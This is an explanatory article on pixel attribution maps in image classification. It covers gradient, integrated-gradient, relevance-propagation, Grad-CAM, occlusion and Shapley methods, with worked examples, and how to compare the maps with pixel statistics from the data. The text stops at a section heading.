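# Pixel attribution maps in image classification and how to check them against data statistics

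## What a pixel attribution map claims to show

A pixel attribution map gives each pixel of an image a score, which people use to judge how much that pixel mattered when a classifier labelled the image. Software usually draws the map as a coloured overlay, with hot colours where the scores are high. Other names for it include heatmap, saliency map and relevance map, and *Saliency Maps*, a chapter of Christoph Molnar's textbook *Interpretable Machine Learning*, lists several more. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) presented one of the first such maps in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*. They wanted to rank the pixels of a photograph by their influence on the score that a neural network gave to a chosen class. Researchers have since proposed dozens of methods, which often give different maps for the same image and classifier.

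### Scores, gradients and maps

A classifier is a function. Its input is the list of pixel values of an image, and its output is one number for each class. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has three values per pixel (red, green and blue), which makes 150,528 numbers; a classifier for horses, dogs and cats turns them into three. These raw outputs are the scores, also called logits, and they can be any real numbers, negative ones included. Most classifiers then pass the scores through the softmax function, which turns them into positive numbers that add up to 1 and that one can read as probabilities. If $z_c$ is the score of class $c$, its probability is

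$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_i e^{z_i}}$$

Scores of 4 for horse, 2 for dog and 1 for cat become probabilities of about 84, 11 and 4 per cent. Scores of 14, 12 and 11 give the same percentages, because adding the same amount to every score cancels out in the softmax fraction.

That cancellation matters for maps, as Lerma and Lucas (2023) point out in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*. If brightening one pixel raises all three scores at the same high rate, the horse score responds strongly but the horse probability does not change, so a map made from the score can mark the pixel while a map made from the probability leaves it blank. Two networks can give the same probabilities for an image and all its close variants, yet differ widely in how their raw scores respond to its pixels. Lerma and Lucas favour probabilities, with exceptions for some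 methods. Simonyan and colleagues had preferred raw scores, at least for a companion technique that synthesises a typical image of a class, because the probability of a class also rises when the scores of the other classes fall. Both choices are defensible, but a map is ambiguous if its maker does not state which one was used.

"How the score responds to a pixel" has a precise meaning. Take one photograph and one class score, make a single pixel value slightly larger, leave all the others alone, and note how fast the score rises or falls. That rate is the derivative of the score with respect to that pixel value. The list of all these rates is the gradient. Simonyan and colleagues motivate it with the simplest possible classifier, whose score is a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant:

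$$S_c(x) = w_c \cdot x + b_c$$

In this classifier the gradient is the list of weights $w_c$, which is the same for every image. Very close to any one image, a deep network behaves almost like a weighted sum. The gradient at that image gives the weights, which differ from image to image. A positive value means brightening the pixel raises the score, and a large value of either sign means a small change in the pixel has a large effect. The gradient describes only small changes, so it can be close to zero for a pixel whose complete removal would change the label.

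An attribution map turns this or similar information into one number per pixel. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues, 2022) defines an attribution method as a function of a model, an image and an output class. Changing any of these may change the map. In a colour image each pixel has three values, but the map has only one. Simonyan and colleagues kept the largest of the three in absolute size, while Gevaert and colleagues take the average.

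In some maps, a pixel's value is a sensitivity, as with the gradient. In others it is a share: the method divides the image's score, or the difference between that score and the score of a reference image (a black one, say), among the pixels, so that their values add up to the total. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) survey methods that divide credit in this broad sense and conclude that "there is no assumption-free feature-attribution method". They also distinguish attribution from causal analysis. A claim about how a prediction would change if someone intervened on a feature in the world requires assumptions about how the data came about, which studies that use attribution methods seldom state.

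The choice of class matters as much as the method. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a photograph of a husky. A user may want to know why the classifier gave the label "husky", why it chose "husky" and not "shih-tzu", or why it chose "dog" at all. A map that marks the texture of the fur may be relevant when the alternative is another breed but irrelevant when the alternative is a cat. Most maps explain only why the classifier gave a single label, so a viewer who has a comparison in mind will misread them.

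### One image or many, the model or the data

Gevaert and colleagues classify attributions as local or global, and as model-centred or data-centred. A local attribution applies to one image, while a global attribution applies to a whole dataset. A model-centred attribution measures how much a feature matters to a particular trained model, while a data-centred attribution measures how informative the feature is in the data, regardless of which model is trained on them.

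The difference between local and global explanations is easy to underrate with images. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) illustrates it with ships. The best sign of a ship may be the wheelhouse in one photograph, the sails in another and the bow in a third. If the maps are averaged over many ships, the most prominent region is the centre of the picture, because that is where photographers put ships. The average correctly summarises the collection but is a poor guide to any one photograph in it.

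The distinction between model and data matters more for checking a map. A model often needs only some of the informative features, so it can ignore a pixel that carries plenty of information about the class. It can also use features that carry none, which Gevaert and colleagues attribute to overfitting, where a model fits accidents of its training examples. *Inherent Inconsistencies of Feature Importance* (Harel, Obolski and Gilad-Bachrach, 2022) gives the example of a dataset that records people's height in both centimetres and inches. The two columns are equally informative, but a model may use only one, and an accurate account of that model assigns no importance to the other. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph also resemble each other closely, though less perfectly than the two height columns.

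The distinctions between local and global and between model-centred and data-centred give four kinds of importance. Commonly used attribution maps are local and model-centred. A statistical map, which shows how strongly each pixel or region is associated with the class across a dataset, is global and data-centred, and one can compute it without the classifier under study. Because the two maps differ in both respects, a mismatch between them has several possible causes. Local, data-centred importance would be the natural comparison for a single heatmap, but Harel and colleagues describe it as unexplored. Measuring it would require determining, for instance, which characteristic of a given patient caused that patient's stroke, and such individual causes are very hard to estimate. *Marginal Contribution Feature Importance* (2020) makes the same distinction between model and data under other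 names, using "natural" for importance that belongs to the phenomenon in the world.

### Three questions about a watermark

Suppose that someone trains a classifier on photographs of dogs and cats from the web, and that many of the photographs carry a translucent watermark at the top. Part of the mark lies over the animal and part over plain background. About the part over the background one can ask:

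- Is it informative in the data? It is if the mark turns up more often on dogs than on cats, or the other way round. Counting settles this, and no classifier comes into it.
- Does the model rely on it? It does if the classifier's output changes when someone alters that part of the picture in a stated way, for example by putting back the background without the mark.
- Does the map highlight it? This is a matter of reading the scores in that region and comparing them with the scores elsewhere.

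The answers can come in any combination. In the table, "informative" means informative on its own, without help from other pixels.

| Informative? | Relied on? | Highlighted? | How it can happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | The mark is mostly on dogs, removing it lowers the dog score, and the map marks it. |
| Yes | Yes | No | Same data and classifier, but the score has levelled off: a slight change to the mark does nothing, so a gradient map leaves it blank. |
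| Yes | No | Yes | The mark is mostly on dogs, but the classifier responds to the animals; the map picks out the bright lettering anyway. |
| Yes | No | No | Same data and classifier; the map marks only the animal. |
| No | Yes | Yes | The mark is equally common on both animals; the classifier uses the part over the background to correct for the part over the animal, and the map marks it. |
| No | Yes | No | Same data and classifier; the map is too coarse to separate the mark from its surroundings. |
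| No | No | Yes | The mark is equally common on both and the classifier ignores it; the map picks out the lettering. |
| No | No | No | Same data and classifier; the map is blank there. |

In the rows where the classifier relies on an uninformative region, that region is what statisticians call a suppressor. It has no association with the class by itself, but it helps the model remove noise from pixels that are associated with it. The region is informative when combined with the pixels over the animal, so anyone who calls a pixel informative has to say whether they mean alone or jointly with other pixels.

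Four of the eight rows have a highlighted watermark, and each describes a different situation. In one, the classifier has learned something that will fail on photographs without watermarks. In another, nothing is wrong with the classifier, and the map highlights the watermark only because the lettering is conspicuous. A person who has only the heatmap cannot tell these situations apart. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, built datasets of watermarked cat and dog images to separate such cases under controlled conditions.

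The example is based on a well-known case in PASCAL VOC 2007, a public collection of photographs for testing image classifiers. About a fifth of the horse pictures had a source tag in a corner, which the organisers and participants of the PASCAL VOC competition overlooked for years, according to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019). Lapuschkin and colleagues compared two classifiers trained on these photographs, only one of which relied on the tag. The tag was equally informative for both, so nobody could have identified that classifier from the data alone.

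### What people want from a map

Developers most often use pixel attribution maps for debugging. When a classifier mislabels an image, they want to know which parts of the image the output depends on, so the map has to reflect what the model relies on. They may then check separately whether those parts are informative in the data.

A shortcut is a feature that goes with the class in the training data but not elsewhere, like the copyright tag on the horse images. To identify one, an investigator needs to know that the feature is informative in the training data, that the model relies on it, and that it doesn't go with the class elsewhere. The third fact, here that images of horses don't generally have copyright tags, is in neither the map nor the dataset.

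In scientific discovery, the model is only an instrument. Trofimova, Böttger and colleagues (2026), in *Deep learning aging marker from retinal images*, trained a model to estimate age from photographs of the retina, and used maps of the model's attention to investigate which structures of the eye show ageing in women and in men. The model outputs an age rather than a class, but the reasoning is the same. In *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images*, a classifier separates male from female eyes. The maps mark different regions for the two sexes, which is the basis for the study's hypothesis that the information about sex lies in different places in male and female eyes. This hypothesis about eyes depends on two inferences, one from the map to the model and one from the model to the data, and either can fail.

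People also use maps to decide whether to trust a single decision. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a radiologist, who would probably accept a cancer diagnosis more readily on hearing that the program based it on the same patch of tissue the radiologist finds suspicious. This is perhaps the use with the most at stake, because the person looking at the map has to act on it. *Scientific Explanations in Health Sciences* (2026) warns that such maps can raise users' confidence even when they do not match how the model reached its output, so a bad map can do harm without anyone noticing.

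Different people have these uses, though they may all be looking at the same kind of heatmap. *GFGE* (2026), which proposes a single framework for describing explanation methods, distinguishes the developer from the domain expert, who asks whether a prediction agrees with what the field knows, and from the person affected, who asks what could have changed the outcome. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) contrasts a rejected loan applicant, who needs to know about the bank's particular model, with a biologist, who wants to find the genes behind a drug response and does not care about any particular model. Haufe and colleagues go further and hold that no current method can serve regulators, physicians and developers at once.

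### Maps that look right

Most people judge a heatmap by whether it highlights the area where they would have looked themselves. It is easy to do this with the retinal and radiological examples, but it is a weak check. *Saliency Maps* shows a photograph of a bowl of ramen that a network correctly labelled "soup bowl". One method's map marks the eggs, the meat and the area around the chopsticks, while another's marks the egg and the upper part of the bowl. One can give a plausible explanation for either map, but there is no known correct answer to check it against.

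Viewers judge whether a region is informative by what they know about dogs or soup, but a dataset can have regularities that nobody knows about, such as the horse tags. Haufe and colleagues also note the opposite error, in which an expert rejects a correct map because it shows a real pattern that is new to them.

A bright patch on the dog shows only that the patch and the dog overlap, not that the classifier relied on the dog. Photographers tend to put the animal in the middle, and the animal usually has sharper edges than the grass behind it, so a blurred spot in the centre of the frame or the output of an edge filter would often look just as sensible without any classifier. Researchers call a map's agreement with human judgement plausibility, and its agreement with what the model relies on faithfulness. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) point out in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* that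 the two can differ when training rewards a model for producing maps that agree with human annotations, because the model may still rely on a shortcut.

One can check whether the map highlights the region by comparing the scores inside it with those outside. Judging by eye is unreliable because the colour scale, the smoothing and the cut-off below which the overlay turns transparent all affect which areas look bright. A viewer who expects the dog to be highlighted will also overlook a good deal of colour elsewhere.

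## Computing an attribution map and choosing its settings

Every attribution method compares the image with some altered version of it. The alteration may be a tiny change in brightness, a grey square over one patch or the replacement of the whole picture by a black one, and the scores depend on which it is. A function of two pixels is enough to show this. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, use a small network whose output is

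$$f(x_1, x_2) = \min(x_1 + x_2,\ 1)$$

Each pixel ranges from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The output rises with the total brightness until it reaches 1, then stays there. In the image (1, 1), both pixels are white, although one white pixel would be enough for an output of 1.

This network has the same parts as a large classifier. Each unit multiplies the outputs of the units below it by weights, adds the products and a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a nonlinear function. The usual choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The example written with a ReLU is $1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x_1 - x_2)$.

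### Gradient and gradient times input

To get the gradient, software runs the image through the network and then works back from the chosen output, layer by layer, multiplying derivatives as it goes. This backward pass, called backpropagation, gives the derivative for every pixel at once:

$$g_i = \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}$$

A score of zero means that slightly changing the pixel does not change the output. In the example, both gradients are 0 because the total brightness is 2 and the output stopped rising at 1, an effect researchers call saturation. A negative score means that slightly brightening the pixel would lower the output, but the pixel isn't necessarily evidence against the class. A dog's black nose, for instance, may have a negative gradient because a paler nose would look less like a dog's.

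Gradient times input multiplies each derivative by the pixel's value, $x_i g_i$. For a classifier that is a weighted sum of pixels, this product is exactly what the pixel adds to the output. For a deep network, it estimates how much the output would fall if the pixel were set to zero, based on the slope at the image. As Shrikumar and colleagues point out, the method therefore implicitly uses an image of zeros as its reference. A pixel's score is zero if its value or gradient is zero. A negative score means that, by this estimate, setting the pixel to zero would raise the output.

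A zero pixel is not always black. Simonyan and colleagues subtracted the average from their training images, so a zero pixel in their network's input has the average colour.

Gradient times input can also change abruptly when the input changes only slightly. For example, a single ReLU with a bias of −10 outputs zero until its input exceeds 10. Just above 10, the output is close to zero, but the method assigns slightly more than 10 to the input and −10 to the bias. Just below 10, both attributions are zero. In the two-pixel example, the gradients are zero, so the products are zero too.

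### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, get round saturation by measuring the gradient at many points between a reference image $x'$ and the actual image $x$:

$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 g_i\big(x^{(\alpha)}\big)\, d\alpha, \qquad x^{(\alpha)} = (1-\alpha)\,x' + \alpha\,x$$

Here $x^{(\alpha)}$ is a blend of the two images, and $g_i$ is the gradient for pixel $i$ at that blend. In practice the software makes a series of blends, fading from the reference to the photograph, computes the gradient for each, and multiplies the average gradient by the difference in pixel value. The scores add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property called completeness, so their sum can be used to check the calculation. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 blends are usually enough to bring the sum within 5 per cent of $f(x) - f(x')$,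 and recommend using more if it is further off.

In the example, the path starts from a black image, (0, 0), and the intermediate images are (α, α). Each pixel's gradient is 1 until α reaches 0.5, where the total brightness reaches 1, and 0 after that. The average gradient is 0.5 and each pixel changes by 1, so each pixel scores 0.5. The two scores add up to 1, which equals the output's full rise from 0 to 1.

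A pixel can score zero here because it has the same value as in the reference, because the output doesn't depend on it anywhere along the path, or because positive and negative contributions along the path cancel. A negative score means that moving the pixel away from its reference value lowered the output on balance. In a network that grades diabetic eye disease, Sundararajan and colleagues found negative scores inside the lesions and positive scores at their rims. They concluded that the network focuses on the boundary of the lesion.

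### Layer-wise relevance propagation

In *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) distribute the output $f(x)$ backward through the network to the pixels. Each unit passes the amount it has received, called its relevance, to the units that fed it. They require conservation, meaning that the relevance in every layer, including the pixels, should add up to $f(x)$.

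Conservation does not settle how to divide the relevance, and Bach and colleagues give an example of a division that satisfies it and yet gives every pixel the same sign as the prediction. Several rules are therefore in use. Write $z_{ij}$ for what unit $i$ feeds into unit $j$, its output times the weight of the connection. The epsilon rule divides relevance in proportion to these contributions, with a small number $\varepsilon$ to keep the denominator away from zero:

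$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_k z_{kj} + \varepsilon\, \text{sign}\left(\sum_k z_{kj}\right)}\, R_j$$

The alpha-beta rule handles positive contributions ($z^+$) and negative ones ($z^-$) separately:

$$R_i = \sum_j \left( \alpha \frac{z_{ij}^+}{\sum_k z_{kj}^+} + \beta \frac{z_{ij}^-}{\sum_k z_{kj}^-} \right) R_j, \qquad \alpha + \beta = 1$$

Suppose a unit with relevance 2 and no bias receives +3 from one input and −1 from another. The epsilon rule with a tiny $\varepsilon$ assigns these inputs relevances of about 3 and −1. With $\varepsilon = 1$ it assigns 2 and about −0.67, so a third of the unit's relevance is lost. The alpha-beta rule assigns 4 and −2 if α is 2 and β is −1, but 2 and 0 if α is 1 and β is 0.

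Bach and colleagues interpret a negative score as evidence against the class. But with α at 1 and β at 0, a positive output cannot produce negative scores, so their absence doesn't indicate whether the image contains such evidence. A score of zero means that the pixel contributed nothing to the units that had relevance, or that its contributions cancelled. Under both rules, a pixel whose value is zero contributes nothing and therefore gets a score of zero. Lapuschkin and colleagues had this problem with video games on a black background, so for the bottom layer they switched to a rule that distributes relevance in proportion to the squared weights alone.

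Many published maps use different rules for different layers. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* used the epsilon rule with $\varepsilon = 1$ for the classification layer and the alpha-beta rule for the convolutional layers below it.

According to *Not Just a Black Box* (2016), the basic proportional rule reduces to gradient times input if all the nonlinear functions are piecewise linear, as the ReLU is. Sarpong and Commey state the equivalence only for the epsilon rule in ReLU networks without biases. The two-pixel network has biases, but at (1, 1) the epsilon rule still gives 0 for both pixels, as gradient times input does, because the network's only ReLU is off and passes nothing back to them.

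DeepLIFT, proposed by Shrikumar and colleagues, also works backwards, but it compares each unit's output with its output for a reference image. In its simplest form, it replaces the slope used in backpropagation with the change in a unit's output divided by the change in its input. With a black reference, it gives the two pixels 0.5 each, like integrated gradients. However, DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation can each give different scores for two networks that return the same output for every image, and Sundararajan and colleagues constructed such a pair. The gradient and integrated gradients don't have this problem because they depend only on the function the network computes.

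### Deconvolution and guided backpropagation

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, wanted to see which pattern in an image had made a particular unit respond. Their deconvolution method runs the network's operations in reverse from that unit down to the pixels. Simonyan and colleagues showed that this is the same as computing a gradient, apart from what happens at each ReLU. Guided backpropagation combines the two treatments. If $a$ is the number that entered the ReLU on the way up and $R$ the signal that arrives from above on the way down, the ReLU passes on

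$$\text{gradient: } R \cdot \mathbf{1}[a>0] \qquad \text{deconvolution: } R \cdot \mathbf{1}[R>0] \qquad \text{guided: } R \cdot \mathbf{1}[a>0] \cdot \mathbf{1}[R>0]$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\,\cdot\,]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Four cases cover everything that can happen:

| Entered the ReLU ($a$) | Signal from above ($R$) | Gradient | Deconvolution | Guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
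| 2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 2 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | 1.1 | 0 | 1.1 | 0 |
| −1 | −0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Deconvolution can send a signal through a unit that was off, and both modified methods discard negative signals at every layer. *When Explanations Lie* (2019) notes that this makes the backward pass nonlinear, and the result is not the gradient of the classifier's score. A zero may mean that the pixel has no influence, or that its influence passed through a negative signal that was discarded. Shrikumar and colleagues warn that pixels that count against the class can drop out of the map for this reason. Negative values can still appear because the first layer's filters have negative weights and no ReLU follows them in the backward pass. These values show where the pattern is dark and should not be read as evidence against the class.

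### Grad-CAM

A convolutional network slides small filters over the image, and the responses of one filter form a grid called a feature map. Deeper layers have coarser grids. Grad-CAM stops the backward pass at one of these layers, usually the last. For feature map $A^k$ with $Z$ cells it averages the gradient of the class score over all cells to get a weight, then adds up the weighted feature maps and removes the negative values:

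$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{u,v} \frac{\partial f}{\partial A^k_{uv}}, \qquad L_{uv} = \text{ReLU}\left(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k_{uv}\right)$$

Finally, the software stretches this small grid to the size of the photograph. No score is negative, and a cell scores zero if it makes no difference or if its weighted sum was negative.

The averaging loses information too. Suppose a feature map has the value 5 in two cells, and the gradient is +1 in one and −1 in the other. The average gradient is 0, so the feature map contributes nothing. The variant HiResCAM multiplies gradient and value cell by cell before adding the feature maps together, and would give 5 and −5. Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2026), in *SVD-Fusion CAM*, argue that averaging does most harm with small targets such as a tumour in a brain scan, where the relevant gradients occupy a few cells and the background dilutes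 them. Their method keeps only the dominant spatial patterns in the gradients, which puts it between Grad-CAM and HiResCAM.

### Covering parts of the image

One can also do without gradients and simply hide something. Zeiler and Fergus moved a grey square across the photograph and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. If $x_{\setminus P}$ is the image with patch $P$ covered, the score of the patch is

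$$R_P = f(x) - f(x_{\setminus P})$$

One of their photographs shows a Pomeranian with a ball. Covering the dog's face made the probability of "pomeranian" drop sharply, and the network's label changed to "tennis ball" as long as the ball stayed visible. A negative score means that the output rises when the patch is covered. A score of zero means that covering this patch alone makes no difference. In the example, either pixel scores zero because $f(0, 1)$ is still 1, but covering both lowers the output by 1. Any occlusion test that hides one piece at a time therefore misses redundant evidence.

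A grey square is itself something the classifier has to respond to. Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions*, instead fill the patch with several plausible contents and average the resulting probabilities. They call this prediction difference analysis. The score compares the odds of the class, $p/(1-p)$, before and after:

$$\text{WE}_P = \log_2 \text{odds}(c \mid x) - \log_2 \text{odds}(c \mid x_{\setminus P})$$

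If the probability falls from 0.8 to 0.5, the odds fall from 4 to 1 and the patch scores 2. The patches overlap, so each pixel gets the average score of all patches that contain it.

The filling can come from the same place in other images (marginal sampling) or from a statistical model that predicts the patch from the pixels around it (conditional sampling). With conditional sampling, a patch scores near zero if the classifier does not rely on it, or if the surrounding pixels predict it so well that the filling looks much like the original. Zintgraf and colleagues found that conditional sampling produces maps that concentrate more on the object. A negative score means that the classifier becomes more confident when the patch is removed. In a photograph of a cockatoo, the bird's face supported the label, while parts of its body had negative scores, probably because they resembled the second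 most likely class, white wolf. The method is slow, taking between 20 and 70 minutes per image, depending on the network.

### LIME and Shapley values over regions

Hiding regions in combination reveals redundancy that hiding them singly misses. LIME first cuts the image into regions, usually patches of similar colour, and makes many copies in which a random selection is blanked out. It then fits a weighted sum to the classifier's outputs. With $z_i = 1$ if region $i$ is visible and 0 if not, it looks for the coefficients $\phi$ that minimise

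$$\sum_{z} \pi(z) \left( f(x_z) - \phi_0 - \sum_i \phi_i z_i \right)^2$$

where $x_z$ is the partly blanked image and $\pi(z)$ gives more weight to copies close to the original. LIME usually adds a penalty that favours few regions. A coefficient of zero means that showing the region makes no difference on average, or that the penalty removed a weak effect. A negative coefficient means that showing it tends to lower the output.

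The coefficients depend on how the versions are weighted. If all four versions of the two-pixel image have equal weight, each pixel gets a coefficient of 0.5. If the all-black version has a weight near 0, both coefficients shrink towards 0, because the other three versions all have output 1.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among players. Here the players are the $n$ regions. Add the regions to a blank image one after another, note how much the output changes when region $i$ arrives, and average this change over all possible orders:

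$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\left[ v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) \right]$$

$N$ is the set of all regions and $v(S)$ is the output when only the regions in $S$ are visible. The meaning of "not visible" is also a choice, and it is where the conditional and interventional versions of Shapley values differ. In the example, whichever pixel comes first raises the output by 1 and the other adds nothing, so each pixel's average contribution is 0.5. A value of zero means that adding the region doesn't change the output on average over the orders, and a negative value means that adding it lowers the output on average.

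The number of combinations doubles with each added region. Sarpong and Commey put the limit for exact calculation at about 20 features, so people use regions instead of pixels, and even then they usually evaluate only a sample of the combinations. KernelSHAP, a common shortcut, is LIME without the penalty and with weights chosen so that the fit over all combinations returns the Shapley values.

Shapley values and integrated gradients can differ even with the same reference. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at the point (1, 3) with reference (0, 0). Integrated gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$ because it is the smaller input all along the path, while the Shapley values are one half each. They call the preference for either result somewhat subjective.

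### Why zero and one half are both correct

The scores for the image (1, 1) under $\min(x_1 + x_2, 1)$ are as follows.

| Method | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | What the number measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | 0 | Effect of a slight change in this pixel |
| Occlusion with 0, one pixel at a time | 0 | 0 | Drop in output when this pixel alone goes black |
| Integrated gradients from (0, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 | Share of the rise in output between a black image and this one |
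| Shapley values, reference (0, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 | Average effect of adding this pixel to a black image |
| Integrated gradients from (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | Share of the difference between this image and itself |

All these numbers are correct. Slightly dimming a white pixel leaves the output at 1, as does blacking out one pixel while the other stays white. The output would be 0 if both were black, and since the two pixels play identical roles, it is fair to assign half of that difference to each. With (1, 1) as the reference, there is no difference to divide. None of the zeros proves that the classifier ignores the pixel.

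Any claim about which pixels a model relies on must therefore specify how the image was altered. In this image, changing pixel 1 alone does not affect the output, but changing it when pixel 2 is also black does.

### Which output, and compared with what

Zintgraf and colleagues show how much a map can depend on whether it explains raw scores or probabilities. Their example is a photograph of an elephant whose three most likely labels were all kinds of elephant. The maps for the three raw scores looked much alike because the three kinds share most features. The maps for the probabilities differed, and they showed that the ears decided between the labels. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues explain probabilities, while *Explaining the unique nature of individual gait patterns with deep learning*, which applies layer-wise relevance propagation to recordings of how people walk, uses the outputs before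 the softmax.

There is no single correct reference image either. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend one that carries no signal and for which the classifier's output is near zero, such as a black image or random noise. They add that black may give cleaner pictures of edges. But any pixel that has the same value in the photograph and the reference scores exactly zero, because the factor $x_i - x'_i$ is zero. A black cat is therefore largely invisible in an integrated-gradients map with a black reference, however much the classifier depends on its fur, and so is a white swan when the reference is white.

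Shrikumar and colleagues suggest choosing the reference image according to what one wants to compare the input with. For handwritten digits on a black background, they use an all-black image. A blurred copy of a photograph keeps its broad colours, so the scores reflect the finer detail. Another option is to average the scores over many references, such as training images. Sarpong and Commey use the function $x_1 x_2$ at (1, 1) to show how much the choice of reference can shift credit between pixels. Integrated gradients gives each pixel one half when the reference is (0, 0), but gives everything to the second pixel when the reference is (1, 0).

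Recent variants change the path between the reference and the image. The straight path brings in outlines and fine texture at the same rate. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) splits the difference between the reference and the image into components and adds the largest first, so that broad structure appears before detail. Guided Integrated Gradients, an older method, moves the pixels with the smallest gradients first. Both methods keep the total of the scores the same but divide it differently among the pixels. Kim and colleagues report maps with less speckle, but they also say that the mathematical arguments for their path and for the straight path do not guarantee faithfulness.

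### Signs, colours and smoothing

Turning raw scores into a picture takes several more steps, and each can change what a viewer sees. Many maps, including those of Simonyan and colleagues, show absolute values. This is reasonable if the goal is only to find where the classifier is sensitive. But for the eye lesions with positive rims and negative insides, taking absolute values would produce a solid bright blob and hide the pattern that suggested a focus on the boundary.

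Sometimes taking the absolute value fixes a technical problem. PCG-CAM, which Huang and colleagues published in 2025, weights feature maps by a principal direction of the gradients, and the sign of that direction is arbitrary. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues report that PCG-CAM's score for matching object outlines fell from 47.6 to 10.2 without the absolute value.

The method used to combine a pixel's three colour scores can determine whether the pixel appears on the map. Suppose the scores are +0.6 for red, −0.5 for green and −0.1 for blue. The largest absolute value is 0.6, the average absolute value is 0.4 and the sum is 0. Simonyan and colleagues use the largest absolute value, so they would mark this pixel, while Sundararajan and colleagues add the channels and would leave it blank. Adding preserves completeness, so it suits integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation. Taking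 the largest absolute value suits a search for pixels where the classifier is sensitive to any of the three channels.

Gradients fluctuate a great deal between nearly identical images, which makes the maps look grainy. SmoothGrad adds random noise to the image several times, computes a map for each noisy copy and averages them:

$$R_{\text{smooth}}(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} R(x + \epsilon_n)$$

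*Saliency Maps* repeats the usual advice to use about 50 noisy copies of the image, with a noise level of 10 to 20 per cent of the range of pixel values. Taking absolute values before averaging the gradients, rather than after, can change the map. If a pixel's gradient is +1 in half the copies and −1 in the other half, the average is 0, but the average of the absolute values is 1. Sarpong and Commey explain that the signed average estimates the true gradient of a smoothed version of the classifier. The average of absolute values is not the gradient of any smoothed classifier, and it can mark pixels whose effect has no consistent direction.

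### Thresholds and scaling

Software commonly divides a map by its largest absolute value, so that the scores lie between −1 and 1, or rescales it to run from 0 to 1. The brightest pixel then looks equally bright in every map, even if its original score was a thousand times larger in one than in another. Readers can therefore compare where two scaled maps peak, but not how large their original scores were.

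A percentile threshold has a similar effect. If the display keeps the top 5 per cent of pixels, it will highlight 5 per cent of every image, including one in which no pixel matters much. Simonyan and colleagues used percentiles to find whole objects. They took the pixels above the 95th percentile as samples of the object and those below the 30th as samples of the background, then used a colour-based program to assign the remaining pixels to one or the other. The colour step helped because the map often covered only the most distinctive part of an object. The final outline therefore depends as much on the colours in the photograph as on the classifier.

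### Resolution

A Grad-CAM map has one value per cell of its feature map. On a photograph 224 pixels wide, each cell of a 7 by 7 grid is 32 pixels across. The smooth blob on the overlay comes from interpolating between these 49 values. A reader cannot use the map to tell a watermark narrower than a cell from its surroundings.

Earlier layers have finer grids, and recent variants combine several layers. Winsor-CAM (Wall et al., 2026) uses all convolutional layers and trims extreme values at a percentile the user sets. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues choose layers by how many grid cells the target occupies, and expect finer layers to help mainly when it occupies fewer than about four. In their test, combining layers increased how often the map's peak fell inside the annotated object by 21 percentage points for the smallest objects and 1 point for the largest. The test measures only location,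 so a faithful map of a classifier that relies on the background would score badly.

In occlusion and prediction difference analysis, the patch size sets the map's resolution. Zintgraf and colleagues were surprised that removing even one pixel had a measurable effect, though the signs for such small patches were hard to interpret. Very large patches gave blurred maps, and they settled on squares 10 pixels wide. Patch size affects more than the map's sharpness, because hiding a hundred pixels together can have an effect that hiding them one by one does not.

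### Averaging maps of different images

Averaging the maps of many photographs makes sense if the same position shows the same thing in each. In retinal photographs aligned to a common layout, each position shows roughly the same part of the eye. Photographs from the web are not aligned, which is why the averaged ship maps highlight little more than the centre of the picture. If the maps are signed, positive scores from one image can also cancel negative scores from another, leaving an average near zero where the classifier was sensitive in both.

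When objects appear in different places, relevance can be averaged by object part instead of by position. Lapuschkin and colleagues did this for a network that played the video game Breakout, in which a paddle bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. For each frame, they divided the mean relevance of the pixels on the ball, the paddle or the tunnel through the bricks by the mean relevance of the whole frame. They could then track each object's relative relevance during training, even though the ball kept moving. For photographs, someone must mark the parts in every image, and the result depends on which parts they mark.

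## Measuring which pixels carry class information in the data

A statistical map scores each pixel position by how strongly its values across the dataset are associated with the class. The usual practice dataset is MNIST, which contains greyscale images of handwritten digits. It has 60,000 training and 10,000 test images, according to *Aumann-SHAP* (2026). Each image is 28 by 28 pixels, so there are 784 positions to score.

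### Means, t, F and correlation

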